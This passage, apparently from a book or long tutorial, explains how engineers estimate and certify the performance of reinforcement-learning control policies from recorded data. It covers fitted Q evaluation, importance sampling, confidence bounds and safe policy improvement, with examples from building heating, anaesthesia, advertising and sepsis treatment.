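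The simulated patient combined a published model of how propofol spreads through the body with a curve linking the drug's concentration to the depth of unconsciousness. The curve came from measurements on 18 healthy volunteers. A monitor reports this depth as the bispectral index, a number computed from the brain's electrical activity that is near 100 when a person is awake. Every five seconds, the program read the index and chose one of 15 infusion rates, from zero to 6 millilitres a minute. The reward was the negative of the distance between the index and its target.

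Training used one standard patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kg, and varied the speed of his response at random by up to 25%. The learning rate started at 0.2, and the program halved it each time the policy had almost stopped changing. The program ran 50 million sessions of 5,000 simulated seconds each, or nearly 8,000 years of anaesthesia, in about a week on a desktop computer. Training produced a table of the best infusion rate for every state of the patient.

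Moore and colleagues then tested this policy on simulated patients of different ages, builds and sensitivities to the drug, and added measurement noise and the effects of surgery. After these tests, and with an ethics board's approval, they used the system to anaesthetise 15 healthy volunteers. By then they had fixed the reward, the infusion rates and the learning settings, and the program had learned a complete policy from the simulator. The system controlled anaesthesia more accurately and more stably than other systems had in published results, though Moore and colleagues call for more rigorous clinical studies.

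The program learned in a simulator before it had contact with people, but part of the tuning took place during human testing. In earlier pilot studies with volunteers, noise and delay in the measurements had made the control oscillate, so Moore and colleagues changed how the program processed its inputs.

Building such a simulator requires knowledge that may not exist, as with Luo and colleagues' cooling plants. A sweep also selects the policy with the highest of many simulated scores, which makes the chosen policy more likely to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

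### A model learned from the records

If engineers can't write a simulator, they can train a neural network on the logs to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. They can then run any policy in this learned simulator instead of in the building.

Fellows and colleagues train several such networks on the same records. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where the records are plentiful and different where they are sparse. To estimate a policy's performance, Fellows and colleagues run it in all the networks and take the median return. A wide spread of returns is a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

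The networks have hyperparameters too, and Fellows and colleagues choose these by minimising a quantity they call the posterior information loss. For the kind of network they use, it is

prediction error + disagreement between the networks.

They also look for settings where the networks' error and disagreement are about equal, because a large error with little disagreement means that the networks are confidently wrong. After fixing the networks, they choose the policy learner's hyperparameters that give the highest median return. None of these steps uses the live system.

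On the simulated tasks HalfCheetah and Hopper, these estimates of the true return were off by an average of 120 and 70 points, respectively. Those from fitted Q evaluation, the main rival method, were off by 470 and 550. The HalfCheetah figures exclude small sets of records, where an imbalance between the two terms signalled a bad estimate. Fellows and colleagues also collected the records to cover a wide range of behaviour, which a hospital's logs would not do.

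They then used the same approach to choose hyperparameters for four existing offline algorithms. The estimated and true returns had a strong and statistically significant correlation in 18 of 28 tests, but the estimate was less reliable in the other 10. For one of these algorithms, they compared the approach with a search by trial runs. The search needed between 5,000 and 36,000 live steps to find equally good settings on four tasks, and did not find them within its budget on a fifth. At five minutes a step, as in the cooling plants, the four successful searches would take between 17 days and four months.

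The method is weakest when a policy reaches conditions that are not in the records. Fellows and colleagues measure prediction error on recorded data, so outside those conditions only disagreement between the networks can give a warning. Networks trained on the same logs may also make the same mistake, and then they would not disagree. The hospital's logs come from one controller that nearly always acted the same way, so a policy that behaves differently would soon reach conditions that none of the networks had learned to predict.

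### Ranking policies by fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation estimates a policy's performance without simulating any runs. It needs a finished policy and recorded steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The result is a single number for the policy. The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the policy π fixed throughout.
2. Set the estimate Q(s, a) to zero for every state and action.
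3. For each recorded step, compute the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action that the policy would take in the next state. If the run ended there, the target is just r.
4. Train a network to predict these targets from s and a. Its predictions are the new estimates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.
6. Average Q(s, π(s)) over the states in which the recorded runs began.

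The target looks like the one a critic uses during learning, but here the policy never changes, so the estimates apply only to this policy.

In a made-up example, each run in the hospital has two steps, morning and afternoon, and the controller sets the heating low or high. The logs contain two runs. In one, the heating was low in the morning for a reward of 6 and low in the afternoon for a reward of 1. In the other, it was high both times, for rewards of 4 and 5. The candidate policy sets the heating low in the morning and high in the afternoon, which neither run did. With γ at 1, the estimates develop like this:

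| Round | Morning, low | Morning, high | Afternoon, low | Afternoon, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

The policy's estimated return is 11, although the logged runs returned only 7 and 9. Fitted Q evaluation can thus combine parts of different runs to evaluate a policy that nobody has tried.

The estimate is right only if what happens in the morning doesn't affect the afternoon. If low heating leaves the wards cold, high heating in the afternoon might earn 2 instead of 5. The policy's true performance would then be 8, worse than one of the logged runs. Adding the room temperature to the state would distinguish cold afternoons from warm ones. But the logs contain no cold afternoon with high heating, so the network would have to extrapolate its value.

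Ranking policies requires less accuracy than estimating how well each one will perform. If every estimate is 20 points too high, the best policy still comes first. Paine and colleagues trained 2,560 policies with three algorithms on ten tasks, and found they could rank the policies reliably and choose one close to the best if they carefully chose the learning algorithm and the method of estimating Q. Fellows and colleagues point out that many of the estimates in that study were far too high. The hospital would need to know whether the top candidate is better than its old controller, and an inflated estimate can make a worse policy look better even when the ranking is right.

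Some projects skip the separate evaluation and score policies with the critic left over from training. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) does this for a program that holds buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, using the critic's average value at the end of training. For its earlier results, it had chosen hyperparameters by running the policies in the simulated "real environment".

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) uses almost the opposite rule. It adds the critic's average value late in training to the variance of that average and selects the settings with the lowest total, on the view that value estimates should be low and stable. Its policies performed better when the settings were chosen using trial runs instead. The two rules would often pick different policies from the same set, so a critic's value estimates are weak evidence for deciding which policy to deploy.

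### Ranking from records compared with trial runs

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* directly compares two ways of ranking policies. After offline training, its HiP3 system picks the best five of up to 100 policies for fine-tuning. The standard version ranks them by short trial runs on the target task, while the alternative uses fitted Q evaluation, which requires no trial runs.

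The table gives the scores on the altered versions of HalfCheetah and Hopper after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, where 100 is expert performance.

| Task and source of records | Ranked by trial runs | Ranked by fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| HalfCheetah, a learner's early training | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Hopper, random behaviour | 95.2 | 87.1 |
| Hopper, a learner's early training | 100.1 | 100.1 |
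| Mean | 82.1 | 78.4 |

Ranking from records scored 3.7 points lower on average than ranking from trial runs, which is less than the usual variation between repeats. The trial runs also had an advantage not reflected in the scores, because they could use up to 500 steps for each of 100 policies, or 50,000 steps in total, on top of the 100,000 for fine-tuning. In a cooling plant with five-minute steps, those 50,000 steps would mean almost six months of running untried policies.

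This makes ranking from records look worthwhile for the hospital, but the comparison covers only final scores. HiP3 keeps switching among its five policies and improving them during fine-tuning, so it has time to recover from a poor first choice. The final scores therefore don't show how the policies chosen from records performed in their first days, when a bad one would do harm.

The best candidate at the start may not be the best after fine-tuning. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore starts with several policies trained offline with different hyperparameters and repeatedly chooses which one to fine-tune next, until a limited number of live steps runs out. It measures success against the best policy that any of the candidates could have reached, and does not count losses during fine-tuning.

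*No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (2022) had earlier used recorded data to choose hyperparameters for an algorithm that would then learn online. This keeps the hyperparameter sweep off the live system, but the algorithm still learns there, so performance may drop at first.

### The selection method has settings of its own

Fitted Q evaluation needs a network size, a learning rate and a number of rounds. Suppose it ranks policy A above policy B with a small network, and B above A with a large one. A trial on the wards could show which ranking is right, but fitted Q evaluation was used to avoid that trial. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "chicken-and-egg situation".

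The problem also affects the published evidence. According to Fellows and colleagues, the 2020 study by Paine and colleagues used live trials to tune fitted Q evaluation itself. Fellows and colleagues also used settings that earlier researchers had tuned this way when they compared fitted Q evaluation with their own method of choosing hyperparameters. A team that has only recorded data might get worse rankings than these studies report.

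Zhang and Jiang designed a selection method that has no hyperparameters. It worked on Atari games, where the program chooses from a short list of actions, but did worse on tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a water temperature, because the critics were poor. For those tasks, they combined it with the usual kind of estimator, which reintroduced hyperparameters.

*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for choosing among several value estimates or several learned models. One of these methods did well in a test on a single simulated environment. Liu and colleagues note that importance sampling, which reweights the recorded returns, avoids the hyperparameters that come with such estimates and models, but its variance can grow exponentially.

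The posterior information loss eases the problem because engineers can compute it from records. They still have to decide which settings to search and how nearly equal the two terms should be. These decisions are easier than the original one, but a mistake in them can still rank a bad policy first.

### A guarantee that does not depend on tuning

Thomas and colleagues set a stricter requirement. They call an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy that performs below the user's minimum is no higher than a limit the user sets, such as 5%, "regardless of how any hyperparameters are tuned". *Lecture 12* (Brunskill, 2018), which is based on Thomas's slides, includes the same condition in its definition of a safe algorithm.

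The condition matters because if the guarantee held only for well-chosen settings, the hospital would have to know that its settings were well chosen, and finding that out could take the trials that the guarantee was supposed to replace. Ranking the 81 policies cannot provide the guarantee, since even the best of them may be worse than the old controller.

Thomas and colleagues divide the records into two parts. The algorithm uses one part to find a candidate policy and the other only to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no policy. Engineers can run a hyperparameter sweep of any size on the first part, because the search never uses the test records.

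Hyperparameters still affect how good the candidates are and how often one passes the test. With badly chosen settings, the hospital would probably keep its old controller for longer, but its risk of receiving a worse one would stay within the chosen 5%. However, the method tends to need more data than ordinary algorithms before it proposes any improvement. The test also needs a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, which fitted Q evaluation does not provide by itself.

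## Estimating a new policy's performance from old records

To compute a lower confidence bound for a candidate policy, engineers first need an estimate of its performance. Fitted Q evaluation gets this estimate from a trained network, whose errors are hard to measure. Importance sampling, an older statistical method, uses the recorded returns but counts some more heavily than others. A simple example is a website that shows each visitor one of two advertisements.

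### Reweighting the old returns

The old policy chooses at random, showing advertisement A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The candidate policy reverses these shares. Of 1,000 recorded visitors, 800 saw A and 32 of them clicked, while 200 saw B and 12 clicked. The old policy's click rate was 4.4%.

The candidate would show A a quarter as often and B four times as often, so each record of A gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and each record of B gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The reweighted clicks come to 32 × 0.25 + 12 × 4 = 56, which gives the candidate an estimated click rate of 5.6% before it has been tried on any visitor.

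The same idea works for a series of decisions. A policy's performance is the sum, over every possible trajectory h, of the trajectory's probability times its return:

J(π) = Σ P(h | π) × G(h).

The records come from the behaviour policy, written here as β. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(h | β) changes nothing in the total:

J(π) = Σ P(h | β) × [P(h | π) / P(h | β)] × G(h).

This is an average over the old policy's trajectories, with each return multiplied by the ratio in square brackets. Nobody knows the probability of a whole trajectory, because it depends on how visitors respond. But a visitor's response to an advertisement has the same probability whichever policy chose it, so the responses cancel out of the ratio. Only the policies' own probabilities remain:

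w = π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) / β(a₂ | s₂) × …

with one fraction for each step. The estimate is the average of w × G over the records. Thomas proves that it is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many sets of records, as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take.

### Weights over many steps

Suppose each visitor now comes to the website ten times. If the old policy showed B every time, the record's weight is 4¹⁰, or about a million. The old policy produces such a record for about one visitor in ten million, but the candidate would produce one for about one in nine. In a typical old record, with A eight times and B twice, the weight is only 1/4,096.

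A set of 100,000 records will almost certainly include no visitor who saw B ten times. The estimate then leaves out a tenth of what the candidate would do and will usually be too low. If one such visitor does appear, with a return of 1, that record alone adds about 10 to the average.

Under the old policy, the square of a one-step weight averages 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25. The square of a ten-step weight averages 3.25¹⁰, or about 131,000. Since the ten-step weights average 1, their standard deviation is about 363. Averaging over 100,000 records reduces this to a standard error of 1.15. Even if every visitor had a return of exactly 1, the standard error would be larger than the value the team was trying to estimate.

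Thomas shows the problem on a simulated four-by-four grid, which a program has up to 100 steps to cross. He used 500,000 runs of a random policy to evaluate a better one, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average of the weighted returns was correct, at 0.900, but about 70% of them were close to zero and the largest was 68. In a harder case, the new policy followed one particular trajectory about half the time, but that trajectory had a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ under the old policy. It never appeared in the old policy's runs, so the estimate stayed far too low.

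A heating controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the old policy to choose the recorded action at every step, the weight for one day is 1.1²⁸⁸, or about 800 billion.

One improvement is to weight each reward only by the choices made up to that point, since later choices cannot affect it. In the first grid example, this reduced the largest value from 68 to 1.6. The change makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, such as whether a patient survives.

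### Weighted estimates and their bias

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

Σ(w × G) / Σw.

The result always lies between the lowest and highest recorded returns, so one huge weight can no longer produce an impossible estimate. But the method is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's return, which reflects the old policy. As records accumulate, the estimate moves towards the new policy's performance. When Thomas used the random policy's runs to evaluate the better grid policy, the weighted method still had a much smaller error than the ordinary one.

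A common check is the effective sample size, roughly the number of records from the candidate itself that would give an equally precise estimate:

(Σw)² / Σw².

The 1,000 one-visit records have an effective sample size of about 308. With ten visits per person, it takes about 131,000 records to reach an effective sample size of one. In a real study of sedation in intensive care, *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, the effective sample size was 3 from 2,531 patients, and 8 from 274 patients in a second group. The paper concludes that these effective sample sizes are too small to evaluate its policy with reasonable certainty.

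Doubly robust estimators lower the variance by combining the weights with a learned model of the returns. Their performance still depends on the effective sample size, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021).

### From an estimate to a lower bound

The estimate of 5.6% for the website depends mostly on the 12 visitors who clicked on B. If only 7 had clicked, the candidate's estimated rate would have been 3.6%, below the old policy's 3.9%. The team can't tell from the estimate alone how easily luck could have reversed the comparison.

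Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore compute a lower confidence bound, a number L that satisfies

P(J(π) ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of error, often 5%. If the team could repeat the whole exercise with fresh records many times, L would be above the candidate's true performance in at most 5% of the repetitions.

In their work on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues compute such a bound in three ways. All three start from the weighted returns, X = w × G, of n independent records.

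One is a concentration inequality, a formula that limits how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. A well-known version, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, needs only the largest possible value, b, of returns that cannot be negative:

L = average of X − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For the ten-visit website, b is about a million. With 100,000 records and δ at 5%, the formula subtracts about 4,058 from an average that should lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is valid but useless. Thomas and colleagues got a similarly useless bound in a simulated task where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, although the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316. The average was 0.191, but the formula gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million.

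Their solution is to cap every weighted return at some value c. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the real one. The formula becomes

L = Ȳ − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V × ln(2/δ) / n),

where Ȳ and V are the average and variance of the capped returns. A high cap makes the middle term large, while a low cap removes too much from the average. The formula requires a cap fixed in advance, so they choose it with a twentieth of the records and compute the bound from the rest. On the car task, the best cap was around 100 and the bound was 0.154.

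Student's t-test gives a simpler bound:

L = average of X − t × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of X and t is a constant from a standard table, about 1.65 for large samples and δ at 5%. It assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. This becomes a good approximation as records accumulate, but a few huge weights can delay it.

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the records. It draws n records at random from the n available, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 2,000 times, and the lower bound is roughly the value that 95% of the averages exceed, with corrections for bias and skew. The method assumes that the records represent everything that could have happened. If they contain no visitor who saw B ten times, none of the 2,000 samples will contain one either.

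### How often the bounds are wrong

To compare the three, Thomas and colleagues drew random numbers from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100, which has a long upper tail, as weighted returns do. Over 100,000 trials, they computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers and counted how often a bound exceeded the true mean.

| Bound | Main assumption | Error rate (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
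| Concentration inequality | Independent records, no negative values | Zero in all trials |
| Student's t-test | The average is normally distributed | Below 5% in small samples, then close to 5% |
| Bootstrap | The records represent the full distribution | About 5% throughout |

In a larger run of a million trials, including samples as small as five, Thomas found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%. The concentration inequality guarantees an error rate of at most 5%, but it sets the bound lower than necessary, so a team needs more records to show that a policy is good. The other two methods give higher bounds from the same records, but they limit the error rate to 5% only approximately.

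The gamma distribution also has less spread relative to its mean than many sets of weights. Its standard deviation is 71, less than its mean, while the ten-visit weights have a standard deviation 363 times their mean. With ordinary importance sampling, missing a rare large weight makes the estimate too low, which is usually safer than an estimate that is too high.

The biased, weighted estimates lack this protection. Thomas combined a weighted method with the bootstrap to evaluate grid policies that were worse than the ones that produced the records. With few records, the bounds exceeded the new policy's true performance far more than 5% of the time, because the estimates still reflected the old policy. But the bounds seldom exceeded the old policy's true performance, so they rarely made a worse policy look like an improvement.

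### An advertising study

In his 2015 thesis, Thomas applied the capped bound to advertising on the website of a Fortune 20 company. He used the company's data to train a simulator that represented each visitor with ten numbers. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement on each of up to ten visits, and a click earned a reward of 1.

The simulator then produced 100,000 trajectories, one for each visitor. The current policy made the choices in 90% of them, and a random policy did so in the rest. Thomas notes that companies commonly reserve a small share of users for random choices because this makes the records easier to analyse. He ran the new policy on two million simulated visitors to find its true click rate.

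| Measure | Click rate | Gain over the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.00432 | – |
| New policy, 95% lower bound | 0.00447 | 3.4% |
| New policy, predicted | 0.00484 | 12.0% |
| New policy, true | 0.00496 | 14.7% |

The gains in the table are recalculated from the thesis's less rounded rates, 0.004322 for the current policy and 0.004957 for the new one. The thesis gives a predicted gain of 8% and a true gain of 14.8%, and in one place it lists the lower bound, 0.00447, as the new policy's rate.

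In a million visits, the current policy would get about 4,320 clicks and the new one about 4,960. Before anyone used the new policy, the bound showed with 95% confidence that it would get at least 4,470. That is an improvement of about 150 clicks, less than a quarter of the real gain.

The conditions were favourable. There were only two actions and ten decisions, and Thomas knew the exact probabilities the old policies had used to choose actions. He fitted a simulator to one company's data and used it for both the records and the final test, so the simulated visitors' habits could not change in between. Thomas and colleagues had earlier found similarly strong support for a new policy with another company's data and up to 20 visits, but that test also used a simulator.

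### Actions missing from the records

The hospital's old controller follows fixed rules, so it always takes the same action in the same state. Every other action has a probability of zero, so the logs contain no record of its effects. If the candidate would run the chillers in a combination that the old controller never used, reweighting the logs cannot show the result. The hospital could get usable records by letting the old controller vary its actions slightly at random, but this would itself be a small experiment on the wards.

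Thomas shows that when the records lack actions the candidate policy would take and returns cannot be negative, the ordinary estimate is on average either correct or too low. A lower bound based on it therefore remains valid, though it may undervalue a good policy. The weighted estimate can be too high. Suppose the old policy always takes an action worth 1, while the candidate takes that action half the time and an untried action worth 0 the other half. The candidate's true performance is 0.5, but the weighted estimate is 1 because every record contains the action worth 1.

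### Treating sepsis

This kind of error could kill patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes a policy learned from hospital records that was initially estimated to perform better than the doctors. But the policy always chose a single treatment in a given situation, so a record's weight in the estimate fell to zero as soon as the doctor chose a different one. The estimate therefore often relied on a learned model alone, and according to the paper, a statistical guarantee was not easy to provide.

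*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined the problem with records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The only reward came at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative otherwise.

The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the records link aggressive treatment with death. The records contain almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so the algorithm estimated that an option with no bad results on record might be better.

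An evaluation from the same records might not catch the mistake. In a made-up example, 900 patients with mild sepsis receive no vasopressors and 855 of them survive. Another 100 are critically ill, all receive the drugs, and 50 survive. The doctors' survival rate is 90.5%. A policy of never giving the drugs matches the doctors' treatment in every mild case and no critical case, so the mild cases get a weight of 1 and the critical cases get a weight of 0. The weighted estimate is 855 / 900, or 95%, although the policy would leave every critically ill patient without the drugs. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns of this problem and so does not use such estimates.

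The more decisions a treatment involves, the fewer patient records match the new policy throughout. Patients in the study by Gottesman and colleagues averaged 13 treatment decisions each. If a doctor agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each decision, all 13 would match for about one patient in 8,000, or two or three patients in the whole dataset.

Gottesman and colleagues tested four importance-sampling estimators by repeatedly splitting the records into training and test sets. Scores could range only from −100 to 100, but the unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than that. A learned model gave steadier results but estimated the new policy's score at about 70. The doctors scored about 30, and even a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50 if stays were the usual length.

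They then compared the learned policy with the doctors' decisions, random treatment and no treatment. The learned policy looked best under a weighted doubly robust estimator, but all four policies had similar median estimates, and most of the estimates varied widely. The learned policy's apparent advantage disappeared under an estimator that did not use the optimistic model.

#### Causes that nobody recorded

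A doctor may give more of a drug because a patient looks worse than the measurements suggest. If nobody records that impression, two patients with the same recorded state may differ in how likely they are to die, and the drug will seem to harm the one who received more of it. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, so researchers have to rely on medical knowledge to judge whether an important one is missing.

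Doctors also do not record the probability with which they choose each treatment, so researchers have to estimate the denominator of every weight. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, calls the accuracy of this step critical. Suppose doctors choose a treatment 20% of the time but the fitted model's estimate is 25%. Each step's weight is then 20% too low, and after ten such steps the product of the weights is about a tenth of what it should be.

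The dispute over the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis policy, was partly about these issues. Its developers replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), writing that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ. They also acknowledged that their weighted estimate and its bootstrap interval might be biased. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presents a successor, AI Clinician II, whose estimated performance was higher than that of both the doctors and the first version. These estimates limit each patient's weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰, which still allows one patient to outweigh all the others.

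#### The latest work

Researchers still use these methods for sepsis. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes weighted importance sampling as a fundamental approach. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid doses, used fitted Q evaluation instead. In one database, the learned policy scored 1.94 (95% interval 1.91 to 1.96) and the doctors scored 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87). A second database gave a similar gap. The intervals do not overlap, but they do not account for any bias from unrecorded causes.

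*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) also raises a concern about how records are divided by time. Researchers often sort clinical records into equal blocks, such as the four-hour blocks used by Gottesman and colleagues, but real decisions come at irregular intervals. In this simulated trial, policies trained on such blocks could adapt poorly to irregular timing. Evaluation on records divided the same way could not detect this weakness, so a policy might wrongly appear ready for a clinical trial.

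A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, calls the assumption that no important cause is missing "rarely true". It recommends treating most such results as hypotheses and testing the systems prospectively, on new patients, before they guide treatment. The many favourable estimates for sepsis policies since 2017 have therefore not established, on their own, that any of the policies is better than the doctors.

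### When the future differs from the records

Even an estimate from complete records can be wrong if the system changes after the records end. Thomas gives the example of bacteria that later become resistant to a drug, which makes the estimate for that drug too optimistic. A robot's joints may also wear, so the same command produces a different movement. Thomas and colleagues note that their guarantees are only approximate when the system changes, and that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies daily for this reason.

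More records do not solve this problem. A hospital that needs three years of logs to get a useful bound has to include some from before its latest boiler repair or change in how a ward is used. If it uses only the last three months, the logs will match the present building better, but the bound will be lower and will apply to only one season.

The records may also be wrong. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied how much a few false records can raise a lower bound on a new policy's performance. They note that some sepsis research used data extracted from doctors' handwritten notes, where a drug or patient name can be wrong. They found that a single false record could badly break the guarantees of several methods.

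For example, suppose someone adds one false record to 100,000 real ones from the ten-visit website, showing B at all ten visits and a return of 1. Its weight of about a million raises the ordinary estimate by more than 10. With weighted importance sampling, if the real weights add up to about 100,000, the false record has 91% of the total weight and nearly determines the estimate.

Capping weighted returns also limits the effect of false records. If no weighted return can exceed 100, one false record among 100,000 can add only about 0.001 to the average. Ozisik and Thomas limited the weights in a similar way and tested their method on a grid and on simulated diabetes treatment. Their method protects the guarantee only if the team knows the largest number of false records the data might contain.

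### Evaluating a policy while it is still learning

Thomas and colleagues evaluated finished policies, but a policy in offline training keeps changing, and its developers have to decide when it is good enough to use. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021) combined training with evaluation. In each round, their system receives new records from the existing controller. It uses some to train the new policy and the rest to compute a lower bound on that policy's performance. The rounds continue until the bound exceeds the existing controller's estimated performance.

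The system's test used a version of the car task. A partly trained program produced the records and took a random action 30% of the time. Each of the ten rounds supplied 300 trajectories. Only 20 were for training and 280 were for evaluation, because in this task a tight bound needed more data than learning did. Three algorithms trained policies, and three estimators evaluated each policy, using the bootstrap to get 95% lower bounds. The results were averages over 40 repetitions.

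Two of the algorithms learned policies that were better than the old controller, but weighted importance sampling failed to detect either improvement. The other estimators, a learned model and a weighted doubly robust method, did detect it. With one of the algorithms, both estimators showed an improvement by the fourth round, after 1,200 trajectories. Radi and colleagues explain that the policy moves away from the old controller as it learns, which makes the importance weights less useful. They recommend estimators that depend less on the old controller's probabilities.

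Each round uses new evaluation records, because a policy tested repeatedly on the same records may pass by fitting their peculiarities. New records keep each bound valid, but ten rounds still give a poor policy ten chances to pass. If each test has a 5% error rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in ten tests is about 40%. *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) extends the framework to more tasks and to real medical data, and describes the probability of deploying a policy below the required level as only approximately δ.

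The learned model worked well on the car task, where the car's motion follows a few simple rules. For sepsis, the same general approach gave the new policy a score so high that even saving every patient would not have earned it unless their stays also became much shorter. A hospital's heating is easier to model than a patient but harder than the car. The hospital's engineers would have to check the model's predictions on days left out of its training data before relying on a bound computed with it.

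## Releasing a policy only if it passes a statistical test

A lower confidence bound describes one policy. Before using such bounds to decide on releases, the hospital has to choose which policy to test, how often to test, and what to do after a failure. If it chooses badly, worse policies can pass far more often than the 5% that each bound allows.

### The guarantee

Let D be the records, a(D) whatever the algorithm returns when it receives them, and M the performance that the user requires. In symbols, the condition that Thomas and colleagues set for a safe algorithm is

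P(a(D) is a policy with performance below M) ≤ δ.

Here δ is again the accepted chance of error, and the randomness comes from the records. With different weather and patients, the hospital would have had different logs, and the algorithm might have returned a different policy.

Returning no policy, which Thomas and colleagues call "No Solution Found", never counts as an error.

The obvious choice for M is the old controller's performance, but the hospital has only an estimate of it. Suppose the old controller's true performance is 100 and the estimate is 97. A new policy with a true performance of 98 then meets the requirement, although it is worse than the old controller. Thomas and colleagues set M to such an estimate in their experiments. Ozisik and Thomas mention the more careful choice of a high-confidence upper bound on the old controller's performance.

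### One candidate and one test

In full, the split-records method from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Use the search set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's lower confidence bound from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least M. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

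Suppose M is 100. The hospital has logs of 500 days, so the engineers use 100 for the search and 400 for the test. On the test days, the candidate's weighted returns average 106 with a standard deviation of 60. The t-test bound is 106 − 1.65 × 60 / √400, or about 101, so the candidate passes. If the engineers had divided the days equally, the same average and spread over 250 test days would have given a bound of 99.7, and the candidate would have failed. A larger test set makes it easier for a good candidate to pass, but it leaves fewer records for finding one. Thomas describes the one-fifth share as a rule of thumb that others might improve.

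An ordinary learning algorithm would propose the policy with the highest estimated performance. If that policy behaves very differently from the old controller, the weighted returns vary widely, which lowers the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore predict both the performance of each policy in the search and the lower bound it would get from a test set of the planned size. The search picks the policy with the highest predicted performance among those expected to pass. If none is expected to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

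When records are few, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the search set by luck and then fails the test. One way to reduce this is to consider only mixtures of the old policy and a new one:

μ(a | s) = απ(a | s) + (1 − α)π₀(a | s),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the old policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. The method chooses α by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the search set to check the candidates found with the rest.

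### Why a second candidate breaks the guarantee

Suppose the search produces two candidates, both worse than the old controller, and the hospital tests both on the same 400 days. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. The hospital makes an error if either one passes, so its total risk can be as high as 10%, or 2δ. This is the multiple comparisons problem, and it grows with the number of candidates. If all 81 policies from the earlier hyperparameter sweep performed just below M and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 98%.

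A single test can have the same fault. Thomas considers an algorithm that uses all the records to find the policy with the highest lower bound, then uses the same records to check whether that bound is at least M. This in effect tests every policy in the search. In Thomas's preliminary experiments, the algorithm's error rate was well above the limit.

Engineers can also invalidate the guarantee by adjusting a failed candidate by hand and testing it again on the same 400 days. The adjusted policy is a second candidate, which they chose knowing how the first one performed on those days.

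One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the candidates. To test five candidates with a total risk of 5%, the hospital would allow each a 1% chance of error. The constant in the t-test bound then rises from about 1.65 to 2.33, so a candidate with the same average and spread needs about twice as many test records to pass. Thomas and colleagues avoid needing the extra records by testing only one candidate. But a good policy is never tested if the search ranks a worse one above it, and Thomas leaves open whether testing several candidates with a smaller δ would work better.

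### Repeating the test with Daedalus

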